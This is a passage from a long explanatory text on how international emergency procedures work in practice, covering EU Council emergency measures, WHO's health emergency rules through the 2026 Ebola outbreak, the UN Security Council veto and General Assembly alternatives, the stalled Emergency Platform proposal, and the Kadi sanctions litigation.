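The Council consists of ministers from the member states, and the Commission is the Union's executive. For the first four powers, the Council decides by qualified majority, usually at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the population. Cinnirella finds that, in practice, the heads of government often settle the main decision first.

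These powers can work quickly. On 20 July 2022, with Russian gas supplies failing, the Commission proposed that every member state cut its gas use by 15%. The Council adopted the plan sixteen days later. The cuts were voluntary, but the Council could make them compulsory.

An EU Council decision can bind member states that voted against it. In 2015, the Council took thirteen days to adopt a Commission proposal to move 120,000 asylum seekers from the most affected countries to other members. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it. Hungary and Slovakia sued, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed their case because it found no "manifest error" in the Council's assessment. By the time the scheme ended that September, members had moved only about 29,000 of the 160,000 people covered by this decision and an earlier one.

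In 2020 the Court ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law by refusing to take part. It rejected their argument that their responsibility for public order let them ignore the decision. A court upheld the joint decision as valid, but the three countries still did not comply while the emergency lasted.

Speed also reduces democratic control. The European Parliament is at most informed or consulted about these measures, and the Council's deliberations on them are not public. Cinnirella argues, however, that the Union is less exposed to the usual danger of emergency rule because many governments share the power. She is more critical of a proposal from the Parliament that would let the Union declare a general emergency and give the Commission "extraordinary powers". Parliament would gain a vote, but the proposal doesn't define an emergency, so a court would have little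 to check a declaration against. The Union has already used its existing powers broadly. In the pandemic it relied partly on its economic emergency clause for a €750 billion recovery fund, and critics argued that much of the fund served long-term aims.

EU member states keep considerable power to act alone in emergencies. Under Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a state may depart from EU rules during a serious internal disturbance, a war, or international tension that threatens war. It must consult the other members about limiting the damage to the common market. If the Commission or another member thinks a state is abusing the article, it can go directly to the Court of Justice, which rules in private. Holding the hearing in private partly answers the argument that security claims rest on secrets no outsider can examine.

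The procedure has rarely been tested. In 1994 the Commission sued Greece over its trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia. The Court refused to suspend the embargo while the case continued, and Greece lifted it the next year after a political agreement, so the Court never gave a final judgment.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a joint EU measure replaced unilateral ones within days. Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment on 4 March 2020, and its neighbours protested. On 15 March the European Commission introduced a common licensing scheme for exports from the EU, and Germany soon lifted its ban. The scheme kept supplies moving between members but shifted some of the shortage onto countries outside the EU, which had no vote on the scheme.

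### What the working cases have in common

| Procedure | Who decides in practice | Observed speed | What a state can still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import safeguards | The importing state, with later review | Provisional tariffs first; a final ruling 20 months later on US steel | Raise tariffs on security grounds |
| WTO waiver | All members, by consensus | 623 days for vaccine patents | License patents for its home market |
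| IMF approval | The Executive Board | Often after the restriction has begun | Control capital movements |
| IEA stock release | All members, by consensus | 11 days from the start of the 2026 war | Use its own stocks |
| Ozone adjustment | All parties, with a two-thirds vote in reserve | Under 8 months from adoption to force in 2007–08 | Use 20 tonnes of methyl bromide |
| Shipping amendment | Governments, unless enough object | 19 months from adoption to force for the security rules | Object and stay outside the rule |
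| EU emergency measures | The Council, by qualified majority | 13 to 16 days in 2015 and 2022 | Depart from EU rules in war or grave unrest |

IEA members took eleven days despite needing unanimity, while WTO members took 623 even though they could have voted, so the voting rule alone does not explain the difference in speed. The IEA's members had filled their stocks long before the war, and most of them wanted cheaper oil. The WTO waiver would have taken something valuable from firms in a few countries, and nobody had agreed in advance how to share that loss. States seem to reach joint decisions quickly when they have prepared the remedy beforehand and know roughly what each will have to contribute.

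Joint procedures also work better when someone other than the state claiming the emergency collects the facts. The IEA's Secretariat estimates the size of oil supply shortfalls, and expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. Both deal with quantities that outsiders can measure, which leaves governments less room to exaggerate. But a measurable trigger can still be a poor one, as the oil shock of 1979 showed.

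Several of the faster procedures treat silence as consent. The IEA's compulsory measures, the IMF's security notices and the shipping amendments all go ahead unless someone objects in time, so a slow or divided membership cannot block them by doing nothing. This default is sensible for limited, reversible measures but would be dangerous for irreversible ones.

States also use a joint procedure more willingly when it gives them something they cannot get alone, such as a neighbour's oil or the help of foreign courts. The relocation decision offered the outvoted governments almost nothing in return for taking people in, and several refused. A small emergency allowance, like the 20 tonnes of pesticide, can make the joint rule easier to accept, but a wide exception such as Article XXI lets states that dislike the joint procedure avoid it.

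All this evidence comes from procedures that governments were willing to create, mostly for money, goods and chemicals. None of these procedures lets other states outvote a government on how to defend itself in a war. Even EU members, which share a court and a parliament, kept that decision for themselves.

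## How did the global health emergency rules work in practice?

Health emergencies also have a joint procedure. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a global emergency within days, without a vote by states, and recommend what governments should do. WHO cannot force them to comply. In early 2020 dozens of governments restricted travel against its advice, and in May 2026 three governments did the same within two days of a new declaration.

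### From the first report to the declaration

The rules are in the International Health Regulations, which bound 196 states before the United States left WHO in January 2026. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO warned travellers away from cities such as Toronto without clear legal authority to do so. Its members then made many of these improvised powers permanent, as E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* recounts, by adopting the present Regulations in 2005. The procedure works like this:

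1. A state that detects an unusual health event asks four questions about it. Is the impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread abroad? Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours.
2. WHO can also act on other reports, such as news stories or messages between doctors. It asks the state to verify them, and the state must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, within 24 hours.
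3. The Director-General decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". It must be extraordinary, threaten other states through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the state still disagrees after 48 hours, the procedure continues without its agreement.
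4. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. The Regulations define them as non-binding advice.

Article 43 covers states that want to go further than WHO recommends. Suppose a fever breaks out in Sudmark, and WHO recommends health checks for departing passengers but no entry bans. Norland still bans everyone from Sudmark. Article 43 permits this if Norland bases the ban on scientific principles and the available evidence, and no reasonably available alternative would protect it adequately with less disruption to travel and less intrusion on travellers. Norland must report the ban and its reasons to WHO within 48 hours and review the ban within three months. Sudmark can ask Norland for talks about the ban.

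Under Article 43, WHO may only ask a state to reconsider a measure that WHO finds unjustified. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) describes a stronger rule, a duty to revise or remove the measure. Article 43 allows exceptions subject to an objective test and requires states to give reasons for them, but WHO can enforce neither requirement.

### Covid-19

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and received information on 3 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January, a week later. In that week confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because China was testing more people. Fewer than a hundred of the 7,818 cases were outside China.

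WHO had some reason to be cautious. After it declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009, critics accused it of overreacting, and the backlash led to several restrictions on its authority, according to E-International Relations.

In January 2020 the Committee did not recommend any restriction on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced an entry ban for most foreigners who had recently been in China. By 7 February WHO had identified 72 states with travel restrictions, of which only 23 had officially reported them. The other 49 (68%) had not, although a few may still have been within the 48-hour reporting deadline or may have had restrictions too mild to need a report. (Governments were also poor at notifying human rights bodies when they derogated.) By 20 April, the UN's tourism agency counted restrictions in all 217 destinations it tracks.

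Many governments did little else until 11 March, when Tedros called Covid-19 a pandemic, a word that had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time. He had declared an emergency under the Regulations 41 days earlier.

Two review bodies reported in May 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the Committee's first meeting. It criticized governments more harshly for what they did afterwards, calling February 2020 a lost month. It recommended letting WHO publish information about outbreaks without a government's consent and send investigators at short notice. A separate committee reviewed the Regulations and thought that most of the rules were sound but that states had failed to carry them out, above all by not preparing.

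Declaring the emergency a week earlier would probably have helped less than it might seem, because most governments did so little once it was declared. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes the global response as "reactive improvisation" and notes that WHO was already weak and had no means of enforcement. The official death toll is more than seven million, and estimates of all excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million.

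### Did the travel bans break the Regulations?

In February 2020 Roojin Habibi and other specialists in global health law argued in *The Lancet* that many of the travel bans were unlawful because WHO had advised against them, research on earlier outbreaks gave them little support, and less intrusive measures were available. Barbara von Tigerstrom and Kumanan Wilson replied a few months later that this conclusion was too hasty and that each ban needed its own assessment. WHO's recommendations are not binding, so ignoring one is not in itself a breach. Where the science is incomplete, Article 43 of the International Health Regulations lets a state rely on the available information.

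A state that refused entry to travellers and did not tell WHO within 48 hours clearly broke the Regulations, whether or not its ban was sensible.

The effect of a travel ban is harder to determine. Suppose infections in Sudmark double every week and Norland's ban keeps out 90% of infected travellers. Norland then receives a tenth as many infected travellers as it would have without the ban, so their number reaches any given level later. The delay is the time infections in Sudmark take to grow tenfold, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings (23 days). If the ban keeps out 99% of infected travellers, the delay is 47 days.

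EPIcx Lab, a research group that studies epidemics, likewise concludes that in most settings restrictions mainly delay the spread, and that governments can use the delay to prepare. A ban is hard to defend under Article 43 if the government then does nothing to prepare. But some governments used the time well. New Zealand, for example, closed its border to most foreigners in March 2020, eliminated local transmission by June and recorded about 25 Covid deaths that year. It would be strange to read Article 43 as making this policy unlawful.

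How strict Article 43 is depends on how much protection a state may aim for. It compares a measure with alternatives that would achieve the "appropriate level of health protection", but doesn't specify who sets that level. If Norland may insist on zero imported cases, only a ban would achieve that, and the test rules out almost nothing. If the level must be one a reasonable government would choose, many bans fail. (The tribunals in Argentina's gas cases had a similar problem, because their answer depended on how they described the measure.) Völkerrechtsblog favours a strict reading, citing work by Forman and Habibi on the drafting history, which suggests that governments wanted to rule out discriminatory and disproportionate measures. No court or arbitrator has decided the point for Covid-19.

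### The 2024 amendments and the American exit

In June 2024 WHO's members amended the Regulations by consensus, adding a higher tier of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an infectious disease must already be a global health emergency and meet four further conditions. It must be spreading widely to and within several states, or be at high risk of doing so. It must exceed the capacity of their health systems, or may well do so, and it must cause or threaten substantial social and economic disruption. Finally, it must require rapid, equitable and stronger international coordination.

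The new tier gives the Director-General no power to order anything. Some governments had proposed deleting the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations, but the final text kept it. The amendments also set up a committee of states to help with implementation, but the committee cannot punish anyone.

As with the shipping rules, a state that stays silent is treated as consenting. States had until 19 July 2025 to reject the amendments, which took effect two months later for most states that had not done so. The United States rejected them on 18 July, arguing that they would give WHO undue influence over domestic health policy. Italy also rejected them, and Austria filed an objection to give its parliament more time. A party that rejects an amendment stays bound by the older text.

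The American objection is weak as a reading of the text, but it has some merit because advice can have considerable influence within countries even when it isn't internationally binding. Völkerrechtsblog cites research showing that governments routinely invoked WHO's declaration in their Covid-19 decrees, and that national courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

By then the United States was already leaving WHO. President Trump had ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, citing the organisation's handling of Covid-19 among other reasons. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved a right to leave on a year's notice if it paid its dues. It left on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid. The Regulations do not make clear whether a state that leaves WHO remains a party to them. The United States had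 been WHO's largest contributor, and according to Völkerrechtsblog the funding shortfall led to cuts in programmes, including in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. In committee the day before, 124 states voted for it and none against, with 11 abstentions. The agreement obliges its parties to improve surveillance and prevention, strengthen their health workforce, and cooperate on research and on making medical products in more countries. Many of these duties depend on national law and available resources, and technology transfers must be on mutually agreed terms.

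The treaty that followed Covid-19 explicitly gives WHO no authority to direct national law, or to require a state to ban or accept travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns. It therefore did not resolve the dispute over travel bans.

The Agreement's most concrete promise concerns vaccines, tests and treatments. States would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, manufacturers that join the system would sign contracts with WHO to provide a target of 20% of their production in a pandemic emergency, as they make it. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. Chatham House complains that the Agreement's critical guidance on fair access is missing or non-binding, but these contracts would be binding if they come into being.

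The details are in an annex that the members failed to finish by their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover and which laboratories and databases would take part, and a few delegations saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The members now aim to finish the annex by the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

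The Agreement does not yet bind any state, although WHO describes it as legally binding. States can't sign it until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs sixty ratifications to enter into force.

### Ebola in 2026

The amended Regulations were first tested on 17 May 2026, when Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports ten confirmed cases as of that day, two of them in Uganda's capital, and 246 suspected cases. Eight of the first thirteen samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak.

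Tedros told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the Committee (WHO (2026)). He had consulted both health ministers first. The 2005 text arguably already allowed this when the affected states agreed, so the memory of January 2020 may explain the speed better than the amendments do. The Committee met two days later and agreed.

| | Covid-19, 2020 | Ebola, 2026 |
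|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 30 January, a week after the Committee first met | 17 May, two days before the Committee met |
| Confirmed cases by then | 7,818 | 10 |
| US entry ban announced | The next day | The next day |
| Known travel restrictions | 72 states after 8 days | 15 states after 11 days |

WHO initially advised countries that did not border the outbreak not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade. In its temporary recommendations of 22 May, WHO did not recommend stopping flights or denying entry, and it asked states to report any measure that affected international traffic (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

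The American ban covered visitors from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, according to Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026). Jordan and Bahrain followed on 19 May, and Canada a week later. Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, counted fifteen countries with some restriction by 28 May, as Cullinan reported in *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (2026). Tedros asked governments to reconsider, which is the most Article 43 allows. Bernama's *Who Chief Urges Countries To Reconsider Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026) reports that Rwanda, and Uganda itself, had also restricted travel from the DRC.

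Some of these measures are easier to justify than others. Rwanda shares a border with the DRC. South Sudan does too, but it had recorded no cases when other countries banned its residents. Exit checks miss people who have caught Ebola but are not yet ill, a stage that can last three weeks. But such people don't usually infect others, so a country can admit and monitor them. Thailand let travellers from the DRC and Uganda land at one airport and quarantined them for 21 days, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). The quarantine was intrusive, but it shows that a government worried about Ebola had options short of a ban.

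The bans also led KLM to cancel its flights to Entebbe in Uganda, because some countries would not admit people who had recently passed through the airport, including KLM's own crew. In July the United States blocked its own citizens in the DRC from flying home until they had spent 21 days in a third country. It had also planned to quarantine Americans at a facility on a Kenyan military base, with no role for Kenyan health officials, but Kenya's High Court suspended the plan (Völkerrechtsblog), something WHO could not do.

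The declaration did not bring the outbreak under control. By 17 November, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and insecurity was the greatest obstacle to the response, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A week later, cases had passed 12,000 and deaths 5,900 (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)). Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, but neither had reported new ones since early November.

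WHO still did not consider the outbreak a pandemic emergency when the Committee met again in August (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). This new tier depends on wide spread across several states, so an epidemic can kill thousands of people in one country without qualifying as a pandemic emergency.

### What a declaration can still do

A declaration can raise money, though not reliably. Kaseya said that pledges for the Ebola response fell from $498.8 million on 25 May 2026 to about $290 million three days later, as governments backed out. The response needed about $319 million. Although the United States had left WHO, it announced more than $112 million in aid of its own.

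WHO's advice can also help a government that wants to resist pressure. In June 2026 the United States urged European countries to copy its travel restrictions before the football World Cup. The European Commission replied that there was no evidence for more border measures. EU health officials had made their own assessment in May, but it is easier to refuse a powerful ally when WHO has publicly given the same advice.

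A declaration also alarms every government, and governments can act on the alarm while ignoring the advice. WHO cannot impose binding duties to prevent this, though the Security Council could in principle. The affected state then suffers for having been open. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and reported it promptly, and within days dozens of countries stopped flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that this was like a punishment for good science. In 2026 Tedros thanked the DRC and Uganda for their frankness, and the first entry ban came a day later.

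If Norland's doctors find a new virus, its government has to weigh those losses against the benefits of reporting it. The Regulations offer advice and some help. The Pandemic Agreement would add a better reason to report, since sharing the virus would help secure a reserved supply of vaccines for countries that need them. But a government deciding today whether to notify WHO can expect travel bans within days and no vaccines from the Agreement until 2027 at the earliest.

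## Can the United Nations decide for everyone in an emergency?

WHO can advise governments to keep their borders open, but it cannot order them to. The UN Security Council, a body of fifteen states, can give orders to every UN member, and its orders prevail over other treaties. This gives it more legal power than any other joint emergency mechanism that states have created, but any of its five permanent members can block it from acting. If none of them does, few legal checks limit what it may order.

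### From self-judging to a joint decision

Before 1945, states largely judged for themselves when they could go to war. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 they renounced war as a tool of national policy, but the American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, assured other governments that each state alone could decide whether it needed to fight in self-defence. This gave the Pact something like an unwritten self-judging clause. At the Nuremberg trial, German defendants argued that Germany alone could decide whether invading Norway had been necessary in self-defence. The judges rejected this argument in 1946, reasoning that nobody could enforce a law against aggression if the aggressor made the final decision about whether its actions were justified.

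The UN Charter of 1945 gave the decision to the Security Council. The design works like this:

1. Article 2 forbids states to use force against one another.
2. Article 51 lets a state defend itself, alone or with allies, if an armed attack occurs. It must report to the Council immediately, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.
3. Under Chapter VII, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter defines none of these terms.
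4. The Council can then order sanctions, which all members must apply, or authorise force. It needs nine votes out of fifteen, and no permanent member may vote against.
5. Article 103 ranks a member's duties under the Charter above its duties under any other treaty.

In this design, self-defence is a stopgap. The Council probably came closest to following this design in 1990. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, the Council demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day and ordered a trade embargo four days later. In November it authorised Kuwait's allies to use force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. But Dill found that in most wars the attacked state decides for itself when to stop fighting.

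A dispute with Libya shows how Article 103 works. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans of the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya relied on a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft, which let it prosecute suspects at home, and asked the International Court of Justice to protect it from pressure to surrender the men. On 31 March 1992, three days after the hearing ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court then refused Libya's request, because Article 103 appeared to rank the Council's order above the treaty.

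The same rule might help Norland with its asteroid. If the Council authorised a nuclear explosion in space, Norland could argue that this decision prevailed over the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Article 103 mentions only obligations, not permissions, but states have generally accepted that authorisations have the same effect. The Council would also have to call the asteroid a threat to the peace. That would stretch the phrase, though perhaps no further than when the Council applied it to Ebola.

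### Five governments that can refuse

The permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Suppose Norland asks the Council to send inspectors to Sudmark's laboratory. If Sudmark is a permanent member, it can veto the request, and if it is allied with one, that ally can. Either veto would block the inspection even if the other fourteen members believed Norland's evidence. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures.

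By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026). Russia and the Soviet Union account for 156 of the vetoes, the United States for 94, Britain for 30, China for 22 and France for 18. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986, according to the research group Security Council Report (2026). These figures understate the problem because governments often don't propose resolutions they expect a permanent member to veto. The *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (Security Council Report, 2026) lists Myanmar and Sudan among the conflicts where divisions between permanent members have hindered the Council.

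The 2026 war in the Middle East allows a comparison between the UN Security Council and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which does not reserve a veto for a few members. IEA members agreed to release oil eleven days after the war began. On day 38, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on security in the Strait of Hormuz that eleven members supported, as UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reported. Any IEA member could also have held up the oil release, but none did, whereas the Council's permanent members disagreed about the war itself.

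There is a reasonable case for the veto. The council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, generally needed unanimity, so the Charter reduced the number of governments that could block a decision. The five permanent members would probably not have joined without a veto. A majority that could vote for war against a nuclear power might also cause a worse catastrophe than the one it wanted to prevent. This argument is much weaker when the vote is about inspectors or food aid.

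Removing the veto would require amending the Charter, and every permanent member would have to ratify the amendment. In the *Pact for the Future*, a non-binding UN declaration of September 2024, governments promised only to "intensify efforts to reach an agreement on the future of the veto".

### What the General Assembly can do instead

In June 1950 the Council was able to recommend military help for South Korea because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and blocked further action. The United States then turned to the General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. In November the Assembly adopted a resolution called Uniting for Peace.

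Under this resolution, the Assembly can take up an apparent threat to the peace if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. It can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from nine Council members or a majority of all UN members. No permanent member can veto the Council's request, because it counts as procedural. The Assembly can then recommend joint measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

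The General Assembly held its first emergency special session in 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Britain and France vetoed draft resolutions in the Security Council on 30 October, and the Council referred the crisis to the Assembly the next day, although both countries voted against doing so. The Assembly called for a ceasefire on 2 November and within a week had created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Britain and France soon stopped fighting, although American financial pressure probably influenced them more than the Assembly did.

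Russia was harder to influence in 2022. On 25 February it vetoed a draft Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, and the General Assembly met three days later. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

The Assembly acted within days in both cases, so its main weakness is legal authority rather than speed, because it can only make recommendations. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the Assembly may organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned, but that only the Council can order coercive action. The Assembly could therefore urge Sudmark to admit inspectors, but Sudmark could refuse without breaking a legal duty. Article 103 probably does not cover Assembly recommendations, so a state that broke a treaty to follow one would still need an exception clause or an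 excuse.

Since April 2022 the Assembly has also held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Liechtenstein proposed this procedure, and Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024) describes it. Having to explain a veto in public may embarrass a government, but the 2024 figures suggest it deters few vetoes.

### Ebola and Covid-19 before the Council

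The Council has adopted major resolutions on two epidemics. Both votes were unanimous, but the second took much longer.

| | Ebola, 2014 | Covid-19, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the resolution | 18 September | 1 July |
| Time since WHO declared an emergency | 41 days | 153 days |
| Reported deaths by then | About 2,600 | More than 500,000 |
| How the Council described the danger | A threat to international peace and security | Likely to endanger international peace and security |
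| Main requests | Send medical help, and lift general travel and border restrictions | Stop fighting for at least 90 days so that aid can get through |

In 2014 Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone wanted help with Ebola, and no permanent member of the Security Council had a reason to refuse. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, in which the Council called a disease outbreak a threat to the peace for the first time. That finding allows the Council to issue binding orders under Chapter VII.

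In 2020 a dispute between permanent members delayed the Security Council's response to the pandemic. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire on 23 March, but the Council took another 100 days to support him. China wanted the resolution to mention WHO. The United States, which was criticising WHO's handling of the pandemic, refused, and the final text left it out. Some armed groups had paused their fighting after the March appeal, but many of those pauses had ended by July. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had adopted a resolution on international solidarity on 2 April.

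The Council gave no binding orders on public health in either resolution. In 2014 it only "called on" states to lift their travel restrictions, and that October Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from the affected countries. The Council could probably have gone further, but its members were less willing to issue binding orders about their own border controls than about terrorism. Six days after the Ebola resolution, it used Chapter VII to order every state to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism.

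### From the Emergency Platform to Action 54

In September 2021 Guterres proposed an "Emergency Platform" that did not depend on the Council. It would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts, and would start "automatically" in any crisis of sufficient scale. He gave the details in a 2023 UN policy brief, *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*.

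The platform was for "complex global shocks", meaning events that severely disrupt life for a significant share of the world's population and have secondary effects across several sectors. The brief's list of possible shocks included pandemics, large cyberattacks and accidents in outer space, but did not name AI. The Secretary-General would decide when to convene a platform after consulting the presidents of the Assembly and, where appropriate, the Council, as well as the affected governments and the relevant agencies. He would consider how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was, and whether existing bodies could cope.

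The word "automatically" was therefore misleading. It meant that the Assembly would authorise the Secretary-General once, in advance, instead of voting on each crisis. The platform would last for a fixed period, which the Secretary-General could extend. It could ask participants to pledge money or change their policies, and could monitor whether they kept their promises, but it could not order anyone to act.

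*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) describes the many objections governments still had. Developing countries wanted guarantees that the UN would not use a crisis to interfere in their internal affairs. Some critics suspected that only shocks that hurt rich countries would qualify. Others wanted numerical thresholds to keep politics out of the decision, or a clear procedure for ending a platform. Some also complained that a platform would duplicate existing agencies and bring no new money.

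Another objection was that the Secretary-General already had the authority he was asking for. There is some evidence for this, since in April 2022 Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without a new mandate, and the Assembly welcomed it the next month. The objection about ending a platform also seems fair, since the Secretary-General would have both declared the emergency and decided whether it was over. But the stakes were low, because the platform would have had no power over governments.

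Successive drafts of the Pact for the Future gave the Secretary-General less and less to do:

| Text | What it asked of the Secretary-General |
|---|---|
| Policy brief, March 2023 | Convene a platform under a standing authority |
| Draft of January 2024 | Develop procedures and convene a platform |
| Draft of May 2024 | Convene separate "emergency platforms", each for a limited period |
| Draft of July 2024 | Develop procedures with member states, including criteria for starting and ending platforms |
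| Draft of August 2024 | Present procedures for member states to consider |
| Adopted text, September 2024 | Consider approaches to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities |

Shortly before the summit, Hoffman expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism, but the final text, Action 54, contains no platform, procedures or trigger. It keeps the definition of a complex global shock and a general promise to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening states. It also says that "national ownership and consent" will guide future responses, and that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock.

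Some states were still not satisfied. According to a United Nations record of the meeting that adopted the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment on non-interference in internal affairs on behalf of a group that included Belarus and Nicaragua. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

The follow-up has been slow. The United Nations' progress page, *Action 54(a)*, lists an internal task team and a short paper on existing mechanisms as complete by mid-2025, with consultations with governments planned for the end of that year. *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) measures progress on Action 54 by how much money is available for crises. Humanitarian funding fell from $37.1 billion in 2024 to $27.6 billion in 2025, when the UN estimated it needed $45.5 billion. Governments discussed the Pact again in July 2026, according to IISD, and will formally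 review it in 2028. As of the July meeting, nearly two years after the summit, there was still no sign of an agreed trigger.

### When emergency powers become permanent

Governments have some reason to be wary of giving international bodies emergency powers. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021) argue that such powers tend to become normal, and that much of today's international system is left over from earlier emergencies. The political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, one of the contributors, has studied why some of these powers last (he calls this a "ratchet") and others do not (a "rollback").

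His main example, which he summarises in E-International Relations, is the Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council began to act as a legislature. It ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, with no end date, rather than responding to one conflict. It also greatly expanded a list, begun before the attacks, of suspected terrorists whose assets every state had to freeze. The suspects had no hearing and no right of appeal.

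In Kreuder-Sonnen's explanation, every emergency power has winners, who want to keep it, and losers, who want to end it. Both sides have to persuade other governments and the public, and they mostly argue about whether the power is proportionate. The case for keeping it is more persuasive if the crisis still seems severe and the measures seem to work, and less persuasive if the measures violate rights that almost everyone accepts.

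| | Laws for all states | Terrorist sanctions list |
|---|---|---|
| Main period of dispute | 2004 | 2006 to 2012 |
| Did the crisis still seem severe? | Yes | Much less so |
| Who bore the cost? | States, which lost some freedom to make their own laws | Individuals, who lost access to their property without a hearing |
| Result | The Council kept the power and used it again | The Council accepted limits step by step |

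In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. Supporters dismissed doubts about its authority to do so as "legal niceties". The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their influence alone cannot explain why the Council had to limit one but not the other.

### Kadi and the sanctions list

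On 17 October 2001 a Council committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to the list. The European Union froze his assets two days later. He had not seen the evidence against him, and he sued in the EU's courts.

The lower court dismissed his case in 2005. It reasoned that the Council's decision ranked above EU law under Article 103, so the court could review it only for breaches of peremptory norms, and it found none. Under this reasoning, a suspect could challenge the Council for ordering torture, but not for freezing a bank account without a hearing.

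The EU's Court of Justice overturned this ruling in September 2008. It said it was reviewing the EU regulation that froze Kadi's assets, not the Security Council's resolution, and that every EU regulation has to respect fundamental rights. The regulation had violated Kadi's rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. The Court left the freeze in place for three months so the EU could correct the procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons for listing him and kept him on the list. He sued again and won in 2010. He won again on appeal in 2013, when the Court found that the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations against him.

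After these judgments, the Charter still required EU governments to freeze Kadi's assets, but EU law forbade them to do so without a fair procedure. The Security Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who investigates requests to come off the list. At first, any one of the committee's fifteen members could still keep a person listed. From June 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommended removal, the name came off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agreed to keep it or one of them referred the case to the full Council.

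The committee removed Kadi on 5 October 2012 after such a review, almost eleven years after listing him. Most people who have applied to the Ombudsperson have also been removed from the list. But the office is not a court. It depends on governments to share their secret evidence, and a permanent member can use its veto if a case reaches the full Council.

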